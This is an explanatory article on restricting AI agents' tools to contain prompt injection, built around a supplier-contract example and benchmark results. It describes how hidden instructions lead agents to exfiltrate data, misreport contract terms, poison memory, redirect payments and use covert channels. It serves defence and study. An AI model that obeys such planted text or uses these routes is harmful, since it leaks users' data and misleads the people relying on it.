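# Limits of capability restriction as a defence against prompt injection

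## What are prompt injection and capability restriction?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, an AI system that produces text by continuing the text it is given. The attacker puts instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a file, and the model follows them as though they came from the person it is working for. The attack matters most for agents, which are models that carry out a task over several steps by calling tools. Tools are functions that let the model do more than write text, such as search the web, send an email or run code. Capability restriction is a defence that leaves the model unchanged but removes some of its tools or limits what they can do, so that a misled model can do less damage.

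OWASP (2026), a community of software security specialists, ranks the most serious risks to applications that use language models. In its August 2026 ranking, prompt injection stayed first and "excessive agency" rose from sixth to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires, which capability restriction is meant to correct.

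### Instructions and data in one stream of text

Everything the model reads at one time makes up its context window. For an assistant, this includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, any files, tool results and memories retrieved from earlier sessions. The software joins these end to end into one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), even though a person would see them as separate documents by separate authors. The model then uses that sequence to predict the next token.

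The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). He based it on SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for other data, such as a username. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the username separately, so that the database never interprets the username as a command. Willison hoped for a language model that would also take instructions and data separately, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling this "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the architecture then in use.

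In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why the remedy for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so programmers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model has no such boundary, since "there is only ever 'next token'". Developers can train a model to favour some passages over others, or mark certain passages as data, but these methods add a distinction that the underlying technology does not have.

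The marking usually consists of role tags, which label each passage as coming from the developer, the user, a tool or the model itself. Training then teaches the model to obey some roles and only take information from others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal activity preserves these labels. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each tag and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on the model. They then gave models text that sounded like a user but was tagged as tool output. In one model, the classifier scored that text 87.6 per cent user and 9.3 per cent tool, so the style had largely overridden the tag. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent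 where this confusion was lowest to 70 per cent where it was highest.

Other researchers are trying to build the missing distinction between instructions and data into the model. An ordinary model converts a token into the same list of numbers whether it belongs to an instruction or to a document. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that applies a fixed rotation to the numbers for data, which gives the model a signal about which text it may act on, starting from its first layer. Models with this design separated instructions from data better than ordinary models, even without special safety training. Someone still has to decide beforehand which text counts as data, and that decision depends on more than the text itself.

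A sentence in a document may ask the reader to send a finished report to a certain address. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out that this sentence is a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to do what the document requests, but only part of the material if the user has asked for a summary. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, describe an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay only if that statement is true, so ignoring all such statements would mean refusing honest claims, and accepting them all would mean paying forged ones. From cases like this, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can stop every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests.

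They assume that the agent cannot check the claims it reads. The dilemma is much weaker when ordinary software can compare the claimed approval with a record that the email's sender cannot alter. But much of what an assistant reads in a contract or on a web page has no such record to check against, and for that material their argument seems right.

### Direct and indirect injection

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines direct prompt injection as an attack by the system's main user, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the system will read, and the user is often the victim. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for*, where they showed that an attacker could influence other people's AI applications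 without having access to them.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses one name for both direct and indirect prompt injection. Some cases are hard to classify, such as when a user copies text from an attacker's website and pastes it into a chat without noticing what it contains. Capability restriction is mostly relevant to indirect injection, where the user is not attacking the assistant but a third party has written some of the text it reads. This includes files the user uploads, if someone else wrote the malicious part.

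### From planted text to harm

A purchasing manager might upload a supplier's draft contract to an AI assistant and ask for a summary of the price, the duration and the conditions for ending the agreement. The supplier could have hidden an instruction in the file, addressed to any AI system that processes it, in text that an ordinary document viewer does not display. David C describes a similar trick in which a job candidate hides text in a CV to sway the system that scores it.

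Between the hidden text and any damage to the manager lie four stages:

1. Malicious text enters the context window. In this case the manager's upload brings it in. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lists many other routes for its Atlas browser agent, among them emails, calendar invitations, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages.
2. The planted text influences the model, which treats it as something to act on instead of something to report.
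3. An action or an answer follows. The model calls a tool, or it writes a reply that differs from the one it would otherwise have given.
4. Harm results. NIST sorts the possibilities into loss of privacy, loss of integrity (the system produces what the attacker wants) and loss of availability (the system stops being usable).

An attack can fail at any of these points. A filter may remove the text, the model may identify the instruction as foreign and not follow it, or the surrounding software may block the action the model attempts. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the same chain with two terms from security engineering. The attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong setting.

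The sink is often a tool, but not always. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described two routes out of a compromised model. The model can use its tools to contact the attacker or perform unwanted actions, and it can influence the user directly through what it writes.

### Preventing an injection and containing it

A defence prevents an injection if it keeps the planted text out of the context window or stops the text from influencing the model. It contains an injection if the attacker can't get the intended result even if the text influences the model. Capability restriction is mainly containment, and it works at the third stage, where the model's output would turn into an action. If the manager's assistant has no function for sending email, it can't send any, even if the contract misleads it.

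The reason to work at this stage is that the earlier ones are weak. If nobody can make a model reliably separate instructions from data, designers should assume that it will sometimes fail. David C recommends estimating the impact of an injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools, and then limiting those tools with deterministic controls, which are rules that ordinary software enforces without relying on a model's judgement. OpenAI compares the model to a customer service employee who can grant refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie and some lies to work, so a separate system caps the refund amount.

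Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the aim more strictly. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They apply this standard to the agent's text as well as its tools, so removing tools meets only part of it. A reply can still carry a dangerous link or mislead whoever reads it next.

Designers can restrict capabilities in several ways, and often combine them. The table applies each one to an assistant that summarises a user's email. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* uses the same example for some of these restrictions.

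| Form of restriction | What the software enforces | Effect on the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling a tool | The model has no such function to call | It can read messages but has no function for sending or deleting them |
| Selecting tools per task | A tool filter picks the tools a request needs before the agent reads untrusted content, and withholds the rest | A request for a summary makes only the reading tool available |
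| Read-only access | The credentials behind the tool permit reading and nothing else | The mail service rejects any attempt to send |
| Limits on a tool's arguments | The tool accepts only certain values | Messages can go only to addresses that the user has approved |
| Blocking the network | Requests to outside servers fail | The assistant cannot open a link it finds in a message |

Disabling a tool and granting read-only access apply restrictions in different places. A developer who only wants to read mail might install a ready-made extension that can also send it. The developer can remove the sending function from the extension, or use read-only credentials so that the mail service refuses to send. The credentials prevent sending even if the developer forgets that the extension has that function. OWASP recommends putting such checks in the receiving system so that no model decides whether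 an action is allowed.

Limits on a tool's arguments are more precise than limits on which tools an agent can use, and they allow more. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant told to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The assistant fixes the sequence of steps and the recipient before it opens the calendar, so text planted in a calendar entry cannot change who receives the message, though it can still change what the message says.

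Network blocking also helps at the first stage, because an assistant that cannot fetch live pages reads fewer pages that an attacker has just prepared. It does not protect against injections in files the assistant already has. For example, the network-limiting setting for ChatGPT described in OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* does not keep injections out of uploaded files or stored copies of web pages.

David C relays a rule of thumb for how much to restrict a model, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The purchasing manager's assistant, when reading the supplier's contract, should therefore have no more access to the company's mailbox than the company would give the supplier, which is presumably none.

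### The supplier contract with and without tools

Suppose first that the assistant can read and send email and browse the web. The hidden instruction could direct it to find rival suppliers' quotations in the mailbox and forward them to an outside address. It could also have the assistant request a web page from the supplier's server and include the figures in the request. Both are exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it, and NIST records demonstrations of each. The manager might notice nothing, because the assistant can also deliver an accurate summary of the contract. Chang and colleagues call such attacks "task preserving" and warn that checking whether the user got the right answer will not reveal them.

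If the assistant has no tools, the quotations stay where they are, even if the hidden instruction completely misleads the model. But the assistant still has to write the summary the manager asked for. The instruction could make it leave out a clause that renews the contract automatically, or state a lower price than the contract does. Chang and colleagues call this content-only manipulation, in which the attack changes what the model says, or the values it passes on, without changing which tools it uses. In their example, an assistant reports a $500 invoice as $50. The harm occurs when the manager relies on the summary and signs the contract. Greshake and colleagues thought people were especially likely to fall for such manipulation because language models write with authority and users take them to be impartial. A manager who read the whole contract would catch the error, but the manager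 asked for a summary to avoid reading it.

Persistent memory, which stores information in one session and brings it back in later ones, can delay the effect of an injection. The hidden instruction could be to save a note saying that the company has already vetted this supplier, while the summary may be correct in every detail. Some weeks later the manager opens a new conversation, uploads nothing and asks which suppliers to shortlist, and the saved note enters the context window along with the question. This is memory poisoning, and deleting the contract does not undo it. Chang and colleagues observe that a stored rule may return as trusted guidance even though it came from an untrusted source. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) likewise describes a document that an agent retrieves once and that alters its behaviour in an unrelated session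 weeks later, with nothing unusual to detect in either session.

If the assistant saves memories by calling a function, an operator can disable that function like any other. But if the operator has removed only email and browsing, the assistant can still save the note and later make the recommendation, which requires no tool.

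## What does removing a tool guarantee?

Removing a tool guarantees that the model cannot call it, whatever the model reads. To put this precisely, let G be the set of tools that the operator has granted. Ordinary software receives every request the model makes, looks for the requested tool in G, and runs the request only if the tool is there. If x is all the text in the context window and E(x) is the set of tools that actually run, then

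E(x) ⊆ G for every x.

A tool enters E(x) only after the software has found it in G, and that check does not depend on x. An operator can therefore block email by leaving it out of G, without having to predict what attackers will write.

Removing a tool doesn't guarantee anything about how the model uses the tools in G, what it stores, or what it answers, since the answer still depends on x. Suppose the purchasing manager's assistant has only two tools, one to search the mailbox and one to save memories. Text in the supplier's contract can't make the assistant send an email, but it can still make it search for rival quotations that the manager never asked about. It can also influence the summary and the saved notes as easily as before.

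G is also a list of functions, and removing one may not prevent the effect the operator is concerned about. A tool that runs code can send an email if its machine has network access, so leaving out the "send email" function achieves little while that tool remains.

Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, present a method for choosing G and describe its protection in the same limited way. They assume that an attacker who manipulates an agent still cannot make it call a tool outside the granted set. PRISM "does not prevent injection from happening", they write, but it reduces the privileges an attacker can reach after an injection succeeds. They tested which tools each type of task needs by removing tools in a test environment and recording whether the agent still finished the task. One assistant with 47 tools often had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report.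 Without the tool for reading cloud files, its success rate fell from 93 to 5 per cent. Removing the command line made no measurable difference, although the agent had used it in 31 per cent of its runs. After PRISM removed the unneeded tools, an instruction planted in the logs could reach only one high-risk tool, the one that files bug reports.

Luo and colleagues call the share of high-risk tools that an attacker can reach from one compromised tool the "blast radius". Across three benchmarks, with models from 2024, PRISM cut the blast radius from 100 to 15.9 per cent, while the agents' task success fell only from 79.4 to 78.2 per cent. The injections that still worked were mostly in tasks that needed to write or change something. The guarantee does not protect these tasks, because they need the dangerous tool to be in G.

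### The case for a fixed rule

The main alternative is to have a model judge whether a text is an attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the judge is also a language model, so an attacker can inject instructions into it. Attackers can also keep trying. The paper cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, on coding tasks, where the attack success rate was 4.7 per cent with one attempt and 63 per cent with a hundred.

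A lookup in G gives the same result on the hundredth attempt as on the first, whatever text an attacker writes and however easily the model is fooled. This is the best argument for capability restriction, and it explains why Willison (2026) welcomed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, whose controls appeared to be deterministic. Willison had earlier dismissed products advertised as catching 95 per cent of attacks, because 95 per cent is a failing grade in web security.

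The argument holds only if untrusted text cannot change G. PRISM chooses the tools from the task description alone, before the agent reads anything else. When it cannot determine which of two sets fits, it grants the tools common to both and asks the user to confirm the rest, which happened in 6.8 per cent of sessions. Access to those remaining tools then depends on the user's judgement rather than a fixed rule. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor whose users approved 93 per cent of its coding agent's permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been harmless, but people who approve nearly every request will probably approve some harmful ones too.

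### The lethal trifecta

An operator still has to decide which tools to leave out. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three features that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to send data out

The untrusted content carries the attacker's instruction, and the third feature sends the private data to the attacker. If any one of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails. In the supplier example, the contract is the untrusted content, the mailbox holds the private data, and email or web access can send that data out. Willison considers this last feature by far the easiest of the three to restrict without making the system much less useful.

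The danger comes from the combination of tools, so checking them one at a time can miss it. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. One common type of access token gives the assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and lets it use them in every project its user can open. Summarising the open issues of a single project takes two read-only tools. In a reported attack, an instruction planted in a public project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish them. A token that only allowed reading the public project would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to fix code, which needs write access.

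The guarantee also depends on when the tool is removed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) studies agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, and compares each with a hypothetical reference agent. This reference agent follows the same plan under the same restrictions, but its model never obeys untrusted text. An agent counts as secure if an attacker can distinguish two versions of the user's data only when some input to the reference agent would also reveal the difference. This standard allows disclosures that are part of the job, such as sharing the user's free times with people who ask for a meeting.

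Dongol proved with a computer proof checker that an agent meets this standard if, at the agent's first read of untrusted content, software permanently removes every tool an injection could call. The manager's assistant would have to lose its email tool by the time it opens the contract. If it kept the tool until it had opened both the contract and the rival quotations, a planted instruction could make it email the quotations before the tool was removed.

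The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call, that the secrets don't affect when the model obeys, and that the attacker cannot observe timing. Dongol's result about leaks also does not cover agents whose model chooses each call as it goes along, although E(x) ⊆ G still holds for them.

### Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta covers only theft. An agent that reads a malicious web page and then deletes its user's files has leaked nothing, and Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, accepted this as a gap. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) fills it by broadening the third feature. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta advises, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

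- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three should act only under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. Meta reasons that the most serious attacks have to pass from A through B to C, so removing any one of the three stops them. An email assistant could read only messages from trusted senders (no A), work in a test environment without real data (no B), or send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (no C). The manager's assistant has to read the contract and may need the mailbox for comparison, so it would have to give up C.

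Willison liked Meta's Rule of Two but objected that its diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe". An agent that processes untrusted input (A) and can change state or communicate externally (C) can do harm even if it has no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to every sensitive system as well as private data, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter to the user's security, for example inside an isolated test environment. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

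Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule stricter than "choose two" suggests. Permission to change an important system now counts as both B and C, so an agent with that permission breaks the rule as soon as it reads anything untrusted, even if it has no other tools. If the manager's assistant can approve purchase orders, it should not open the supplier's contract without supervision.

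*Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post of the same title, raises two further problems. The first is how software can separate untrusted spam from private email when both arrive in the same inbox. Trusting known senders would not help the manager, who presumably knows the supplier. The second is whether "change state" includes changes to the agent's own saved notes. If it does not, an assistant without C can still write to its memory.

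### What counts as a new session

That second problem matters because Meta's limit applies within a session, and Meta describes a new session as one with "a fresh context window". Suppose the assistant reads the contract in one session, where it can access the manager's private files but can't send anything. In the next session, it can read the mailbox and send email but opens no untrusted files. Each session has only two of the three properties. But if the assistant saved a note in the first session and retrieves it in the second, the contract's author has influenced a session that was supposed to contain nothing untrusted.

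The Rule of Two therefore needs more than an empty context window. Parkinson and colleagues, who build on the rule, explicitly assume that the system discards its context, memory and caches when the session ends. Dongol likewise requires a new session to clear everything the model retains from untrusted content, and notes that this fails when an assistant retrieves memories from earlier sessions.

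The two frameworks also differ on changes within a session. Meta allows an agent to browse the internet and then switch, once, to internal systems if it loses the ability to communicate externally. Parkinson and colleagues would refuse the switch, since they count every property the agent has had since the session began. They do this because information stays in the context after the agent loses the access that supplied it. This is a good reason to keep counting untrusted content and private data, but it applies less well to an outgoing connection, which carries nothing once closed. Meta's switch seems sound if the software closes every connection and the agent cannot save anything for a later session.

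### Protected secrets and unprotected answers

Computer security has long treated keeping secrets and keeping data correct as separate problems. In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote rules to keep military secrets on computers confidential. A program may not read data above its own clearance or write to a place with a lower classification. The second rule stops a program that has read a secret file from copying it into a public one.

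Kenneth Biba's integrity model reverses the direction of the information-flow rules that protect confidentiality. As Narisetty and colleagues apply it to agents, a language model that reads untrusted data drops to that data's level of trust and may not then authorise an action that requires a higher level.

Under the Bell–LaPadula rules, the rival quotations must not reach the supplier. Removing email and web access from the manager's assistant can enforce this, because nothing the supplier receives can then depend on the quotations. Under Biba's rules, the contract must not influence anything the manager trusts more than the contract. The summary breaks this rule if the manager treats it as an impartial account, and no choice of permitted tools G prevents that. The summary must depend on the contract to be useful, but it has to do so in the right way, which a list of permitted tools cannot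 specify.

An injection can do harm even when very little text reaches the agent. *L3M* (2026) describes a stricter design in which the main agent never reads untrusted pages. A separate model with no files or network access reads the page and answers one question, and ordinary software converts its reply into "yes", "no" or "unclear". A malicious page can change only which of those words reaches the main agent. But if the question were whether a supplier's contract renews automatically, a hidden instruction could still turn a "yes" into a "no". The secrets would be safe, but the manager would get the wrong answer.

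Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, drew the same distinction for ordinary programs. An untrusted program may leak its user's data, or it "may not perform as advertised". Lampson thought wrong output at least leaves evidence, which a leak usually does not. In the manager's case, the evidence is the contract, which the manager has not read.

An injection can also leak private data by corrupting a stored value. In one of Dongol's examples, it overwrites a value that the agent later sends as part of its plan, through a call that the user authorised. If the manager's assistant had to send the supplier a prepared reply, the hidden instruction might replace part of that reply with a rival's price. The software would detect only an approved tool sending an expected message.

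### Enforcement, exits and hidden channels

The guarantee about calls holds only if something other than the model enforces it. *AgentSecBench* (2026) tests boundaries written only in a prompt, and distinguishes them from removing a secret or capability before the model generates anything. A prompt telling the manager's assistant never to send email is just more text in the context window, and instructions in the contract can compete with it. Narisetty and colleagues list three requirements for the enforcing software, drawn from older security research: it must check every action, attackers must not be able to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

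To protect secrets, the operator also needs to know every way that data can leave the system. Willison calls the possible exits "almost limitless", since a request to another service, a loaded image or a link that the user clicks can each carry data. *Kairos* (2026) describes a design that puts the agent's model, tools and memory inside one boundary and checks everything that crosses it. Its confinement depends on there being no unchecked channels other than the connection to the model's provider, which it treats as internal. In the supplier example, there are at least two possible exits that don't appear in the assistant's list of tools. The application that displays the summary might load an image from the supplier's server, and the image's address could contain a quotation. The manager might also forward the summary to the supplier without noticing that it includes a rival's figures.

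Even when every intended way for a program to send data out has been listed, there may be hidden ones. Lampson asked how to run an untrusted program on private data without letting it pass anything to the program's owner, which became known as the confinement problem. The program could encode data in the size of its bill, or slow the computer down in a pattern that another program could measure. Lampson called the second method a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication.

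Lampson's simplest sufficient rule for confinement is that a program must keep no memory between uses and call no other program. He judged this impractical and doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to Purdue University's lecture notes on a 1975 reply by Steven Lipner, designers can close ordinary storage and output channels with little overhead, but closing covert ones slows the system unreasonably. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) extends the same problem to AI agents that may behave strategically.

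Dongol gives an example of such a channel. A user approves the exact wording of one reply, and an attacker injects an instruction to send a secret instead. The software allows the injected call only if the secret matches the approved reply. The recipient sees the same message in either case, but it arrives one step earlier if the secret matches, so someone who can measure the timing learns whether it does.

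Lampson suggested limiting how much a channel can carry when designers cannot close it. Suppose the manager's assistant may send the supplier one of eight fixed acknowledgements. The wording cannot contain a price, but a choice among eight messages carries up to three bits of information. Identifying one of a thousand possible prices takes about ten bits, so four acknowledgements could be enough if the supplier's hidden instruction set up a code. An operator can allow only one acknowledgement per contract, so that the choice of message carries at most three bits, or close that channel by removing the sending tool.

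## How much does limiting tools reduce attacks in tests?

In the best-known test, withholding the tools a task did not need cut the attack success rate from about half to less than a tenth, and the agent completed as many ordinary tasks as before. That test used a model from 2024 and a fixed attack text that was not adapted to the defence. In tests with other models and tasks, limiting tools also greatly reduced successful attacks, but the amount of ordinary work it prevented ranged from almost none to almost all.

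### The AgentDojo benchmark and its tool filter

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides four simulated environments for testing attacks on an agent while it works: an office with email, a calendar and files; a Slack messaging workspace; a travel agency; and a bank. It includes 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, and 27 attacker goals, such as emailing the user's security code to an outsider. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases.

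In each test, the agent works on the user's task and reads something that contains planted text. Ordinary code then checks the environment to see whether the attack succeeded, for instance whether money reached the wrong account. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too. They also recorded how many tasks the agent completed when not under attack, and how many it completed under attack without harmful side effects.

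One of the tested defences was a tool filter. Before reading anything from the environment, the model itself used the user's request to choose the granted set G from the list of tools.

The filter lowered the attack success rate against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, from around half with no defence to 7.5 per cent. Debenedetti and colleagues explain that in many of their cases the user's task only required reading, while the attacker's goal required writing or sending something.

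The filter cannot help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, as in 17 per cent of the test cases. If all the attacks that still succeeded were among these cases, their success rate there was about 44 per cent, not far below the rate with no defence. The low average would then combine many tasks that the filter protects almost completely with a smaller number that it hardly protects.

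### A re-scoring of the old results

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, November 2026) recalculated these results from AgentDojo's published GPT-4o logs. Shavit set aside 21 tasks for developing a new defence and compared it with AgentDojo's own defences on the other 76. The ranges in the table are 95 per cent intervals.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Tasks completed without an attack |
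|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% (37.6 to 53.2) | 67.1% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool call | 25.4% (18.9 to 31.4) | 82.9% |
| Injection classifier | 7.9% (4.8 to 11.4) | 42.1% |
| Tool filter | 6.5% (4.0 to 9.3) | 69.7% |

The classifier is a small model trained to recognise injections, and it stops the agent whenever it flags a tool's output. It prevented about as many attacks as the tool filter, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer tasks. The agent completed slightly more tasks with the filter than with no defence, but the difference is well within the margin of error, so the safest conclusion is that the filter hindered the agent's work little or not at all in this test.

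The favourable result for the tool filter is more believable because Shavit, who works for the security vendor Silverfort, had a competing design to promote. Shavit calls the filter a strong baseline and does not claim to have beaten it.

The age of the logs is a bigger problem. Shavit also ran a small live pilot with a newer model, GPT-5.2, on ten tasks with two attacker goals each. The planted text reached the agent in all 20 runs, but the agent never followed it, even without a defence, so Shavit did not test a filter. Twenty runs are too few to show that the model is safe, because a true attack success rate of up to about 14 per cent could still produce no successes. The pilot also reused the attack text from the 2024 logs. It does show that the drop from 45.7 to 6.5 per cent was measured on an agent that is much easier to mislead than some later ones.

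### Tool filtering in a coding agent

Stronger attacks can still succeed against newer models. In *VeriGrey*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) built an automated tester that searches for injections that work against a particular agent, and ran it with and without a tool filter. On 31 AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, the tester achieved 69.7 per cent of the attacker's goals without a defence and 17.4 per cent with the filter. These rates are not directly comparable with Shavit's, because Zhang and colleagues count a goal as achieved if any of many attempts succeeds. When there were no attacks, the agent completed 85.0 per cent of its tasks without the filter and 81.7 per cent with it.

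A later test used Gemini CLI, a Google coding agent that people use in real projects. The agent had to fix one reported bug and run a security scan with a tool that the attacker controlled. The attacker had ten goals, such as sending a secret file to an outside server or changing passwords in the project, and achieved nine without the filter and five with it.

A simpler tester achieved only three of the ten goals against the filtered agent, but one of them was a goal VeriGrey had missed. At least six of the ten were therefore achievable despite the filter.

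The filter probably helps less here because fixing code requires general-purpose tools. Many of Gemini CLI's tools can only access the project's directory, but its command line can also reach files outside it. One attack goal that still succeeded was to alter a system file outside the project, which suggests the filter had left the command line available. A coding agent can do little of its job without a command line or a way to edit files, whereas an agent that reads email can do without its sending tool.

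Gemini CLI produced a patch for the bug every time, with or without the filter, so filtering did not stop it from working. This is weaker evidence than AgentDojo's completion rates because it comes from a single bug, and the patches may not have fixed it. Zhang and colleagues call tool filtering a "partial fix", which seems fair because their own tester could still achieve half the goals.

### The cost in unfinished tasks

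How much a tool filter interferes with an agent's ordinary tasks depends on the model. With GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, it seems to interfere very little. *AgentSentry* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 5.6 per cent for GPT-4o with a tool filter, in line with the earlier tests. With Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, no attack succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 85.6 to 6.2 per cent. An agent that can do almost nothing is hard to misuse, so a low attack success rate is only useful if the agent can still do its job.

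*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) also tested a tool filter with Qwen3-max on AgentDojo. The attack success rate fell from 21.2 to 1.5 per cent, and completion of ordinary tasks fell from 66.3 to 48.3 per cent. That 18-point loss is serious, but far smaller than the drop in *AgentSentry*. Both tests used the same model and benchmark, so the difference probably comes from the details of the filter, such as how it prompts the model for a list of tools and how the software handles the reply. Operators therefore have to measure the loss on their own systems.

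Limiting tools can stop an agent from completing a task when the list omits a tool that the task turns out to need. Shavit had GPT-5.2 write a list of tools for each AgentDojo task and compared the lists with the tools GPT-4o had used. In about 15 per cent of the runs without an attack, the agent had used at least one tool missing from the list. The share of tasks that would fail may be lower, since an agent that lacks one tool may finish the work with another. GPT-4o may have kept its completion rate under AgentDojo's filter in this way.

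Many of the tools missing from the list only look something up, so Shavit tried allowing every tool that reads the user's own data. The share of ordinary tasks with a blocked call fell from 16.2 to 8.8 per cent. The number of attacks that reached their harmful step did not rise, because a planted instruction to search the mailbox does no damage until the agent sends or changes something.

The tool for fetching web pages stayed restricted because it can send private data out. When Shavit exempted it too, in a stricter version of the system, the share of attacks that reached their harmful step rose from 2.0 to 5.8 per cent. An operator who wants fewer interruptions should first exempt tools that read internal data, and keep the restriction on any tool that contacts the outside world.

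Limiting tools also interferes more with legitimate work when that work is hard to predict. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 longer tasks that all require this, in which some third-party instructions are legitimate and necessary, such as a request to log in before paying. Agents using the tool filter or other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks. The filter runs before the agent sees the checkout page, so it can't take the login request into account.

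The purchasing manager's request for a summary of a contract is at the easy end of this range, because it clearly requires only a tool for reading the file. If the manager instead asked the assistant to do whatever the supplier's latest email requires, nobody could choose the tools without first reading the email, which is the untrusted content.

### An allowed tool with the attacker's argument

Even a perfect list of allowed tools does not stop attacks that use the same tool as the task. Li, Cao and Xiao call this "within-tool hijacking". For example, a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and a planted message gives a different account number. The agent calls the payment tool with the right amount but the wrong recipient. Checking the tool's name would not detect this. The recipient is an argument, a value that the model supplies when it calls the tool, so a defence has to control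 arguments as well as tools.

ToolFence does this by writing a detailed permission before the agent reads anything untrusted. A separate model sees only the user's request and a trusted description of the tools. It lists the calls the task needs, and for each sensitive argument it records where the value may come from. There are three possibilities:

- The value must match one in the user's request or in a trusted record.
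- The value must come from a particular field in the output of a particular tool, such as the account number in the file the user named.
- The agent may choose the value freely, because nothing important depends on it.

The permission also limits how often the agent can make the call. Ordinary software checks every call against the permission, so a payment to an account taken from another message fails even if the model treats that account as correct. If the agent needs a step that the permission leaves out, a separate model reviews the request and can add the step.

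On AgentDojo with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2 per cent to zero. Completion of ordinary tasks fell from 66.3 to 64.3 per cent, compared with 48.3 per cent for the tool filter in the same experiment. Li, Cao and Xiao also tested how much of the protection comes from the argument checks, using a different model and a benchmark that mixes planted text with poisoned memories. Attacks succeeded 5.1 per cent of the time against the full system and 24.0 per cent of the time when only the argument checks were removed.

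ToolFence did much worse against attacks that spread planted text over several records, so that the harmful action looks like a necessary step in a long task. These attacks succeeded 29.4 per cent of the time with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3 per cent without a defence. This is partly because the model that reviews missing steps can grant too broad a permission. The source checks are also limited, because they verify where a value came from but not whether it is correct. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that a fraudster wrote, the fraudster's account number would pass the check because it comes from the expected source.

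*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) focuses on one kind of tool argument, the destination of an action. An email tool returns the sender's address in a separate field from the body of the message, and a bank returns account numbers in the same way. An attacker can usually write anything in the body but has less control over the other fields. SPILLWAY allows an action if the user named its destination, or if a read-only tool returned the destination in one of these fields and it does not also appear in free text. Fixed rules cover destinations that the user described indirectly.

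A strict check of this kind would refuse some legitimate requests, such as sending a report to an address given in the meeting notes. SPILLWAY therefore lets a separate model reconsider many of the refused calls. Before this review, other software removes text that looks like an instruction to the agent, and the reviewing model is not allowed to approve any destination found in the removed text.

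Lim and colleagues tested three models in AgentDojo's four environments. On average, SPILLWAY cut the attack success rate from 30.5 per cent to zero, while completion of ordinary tasks fell from 54.0 to 52.2 per cent. Under attack, the protected agents completed 47.4 per cent of their tasks, compared with 41.7 per cent for undefended agents.

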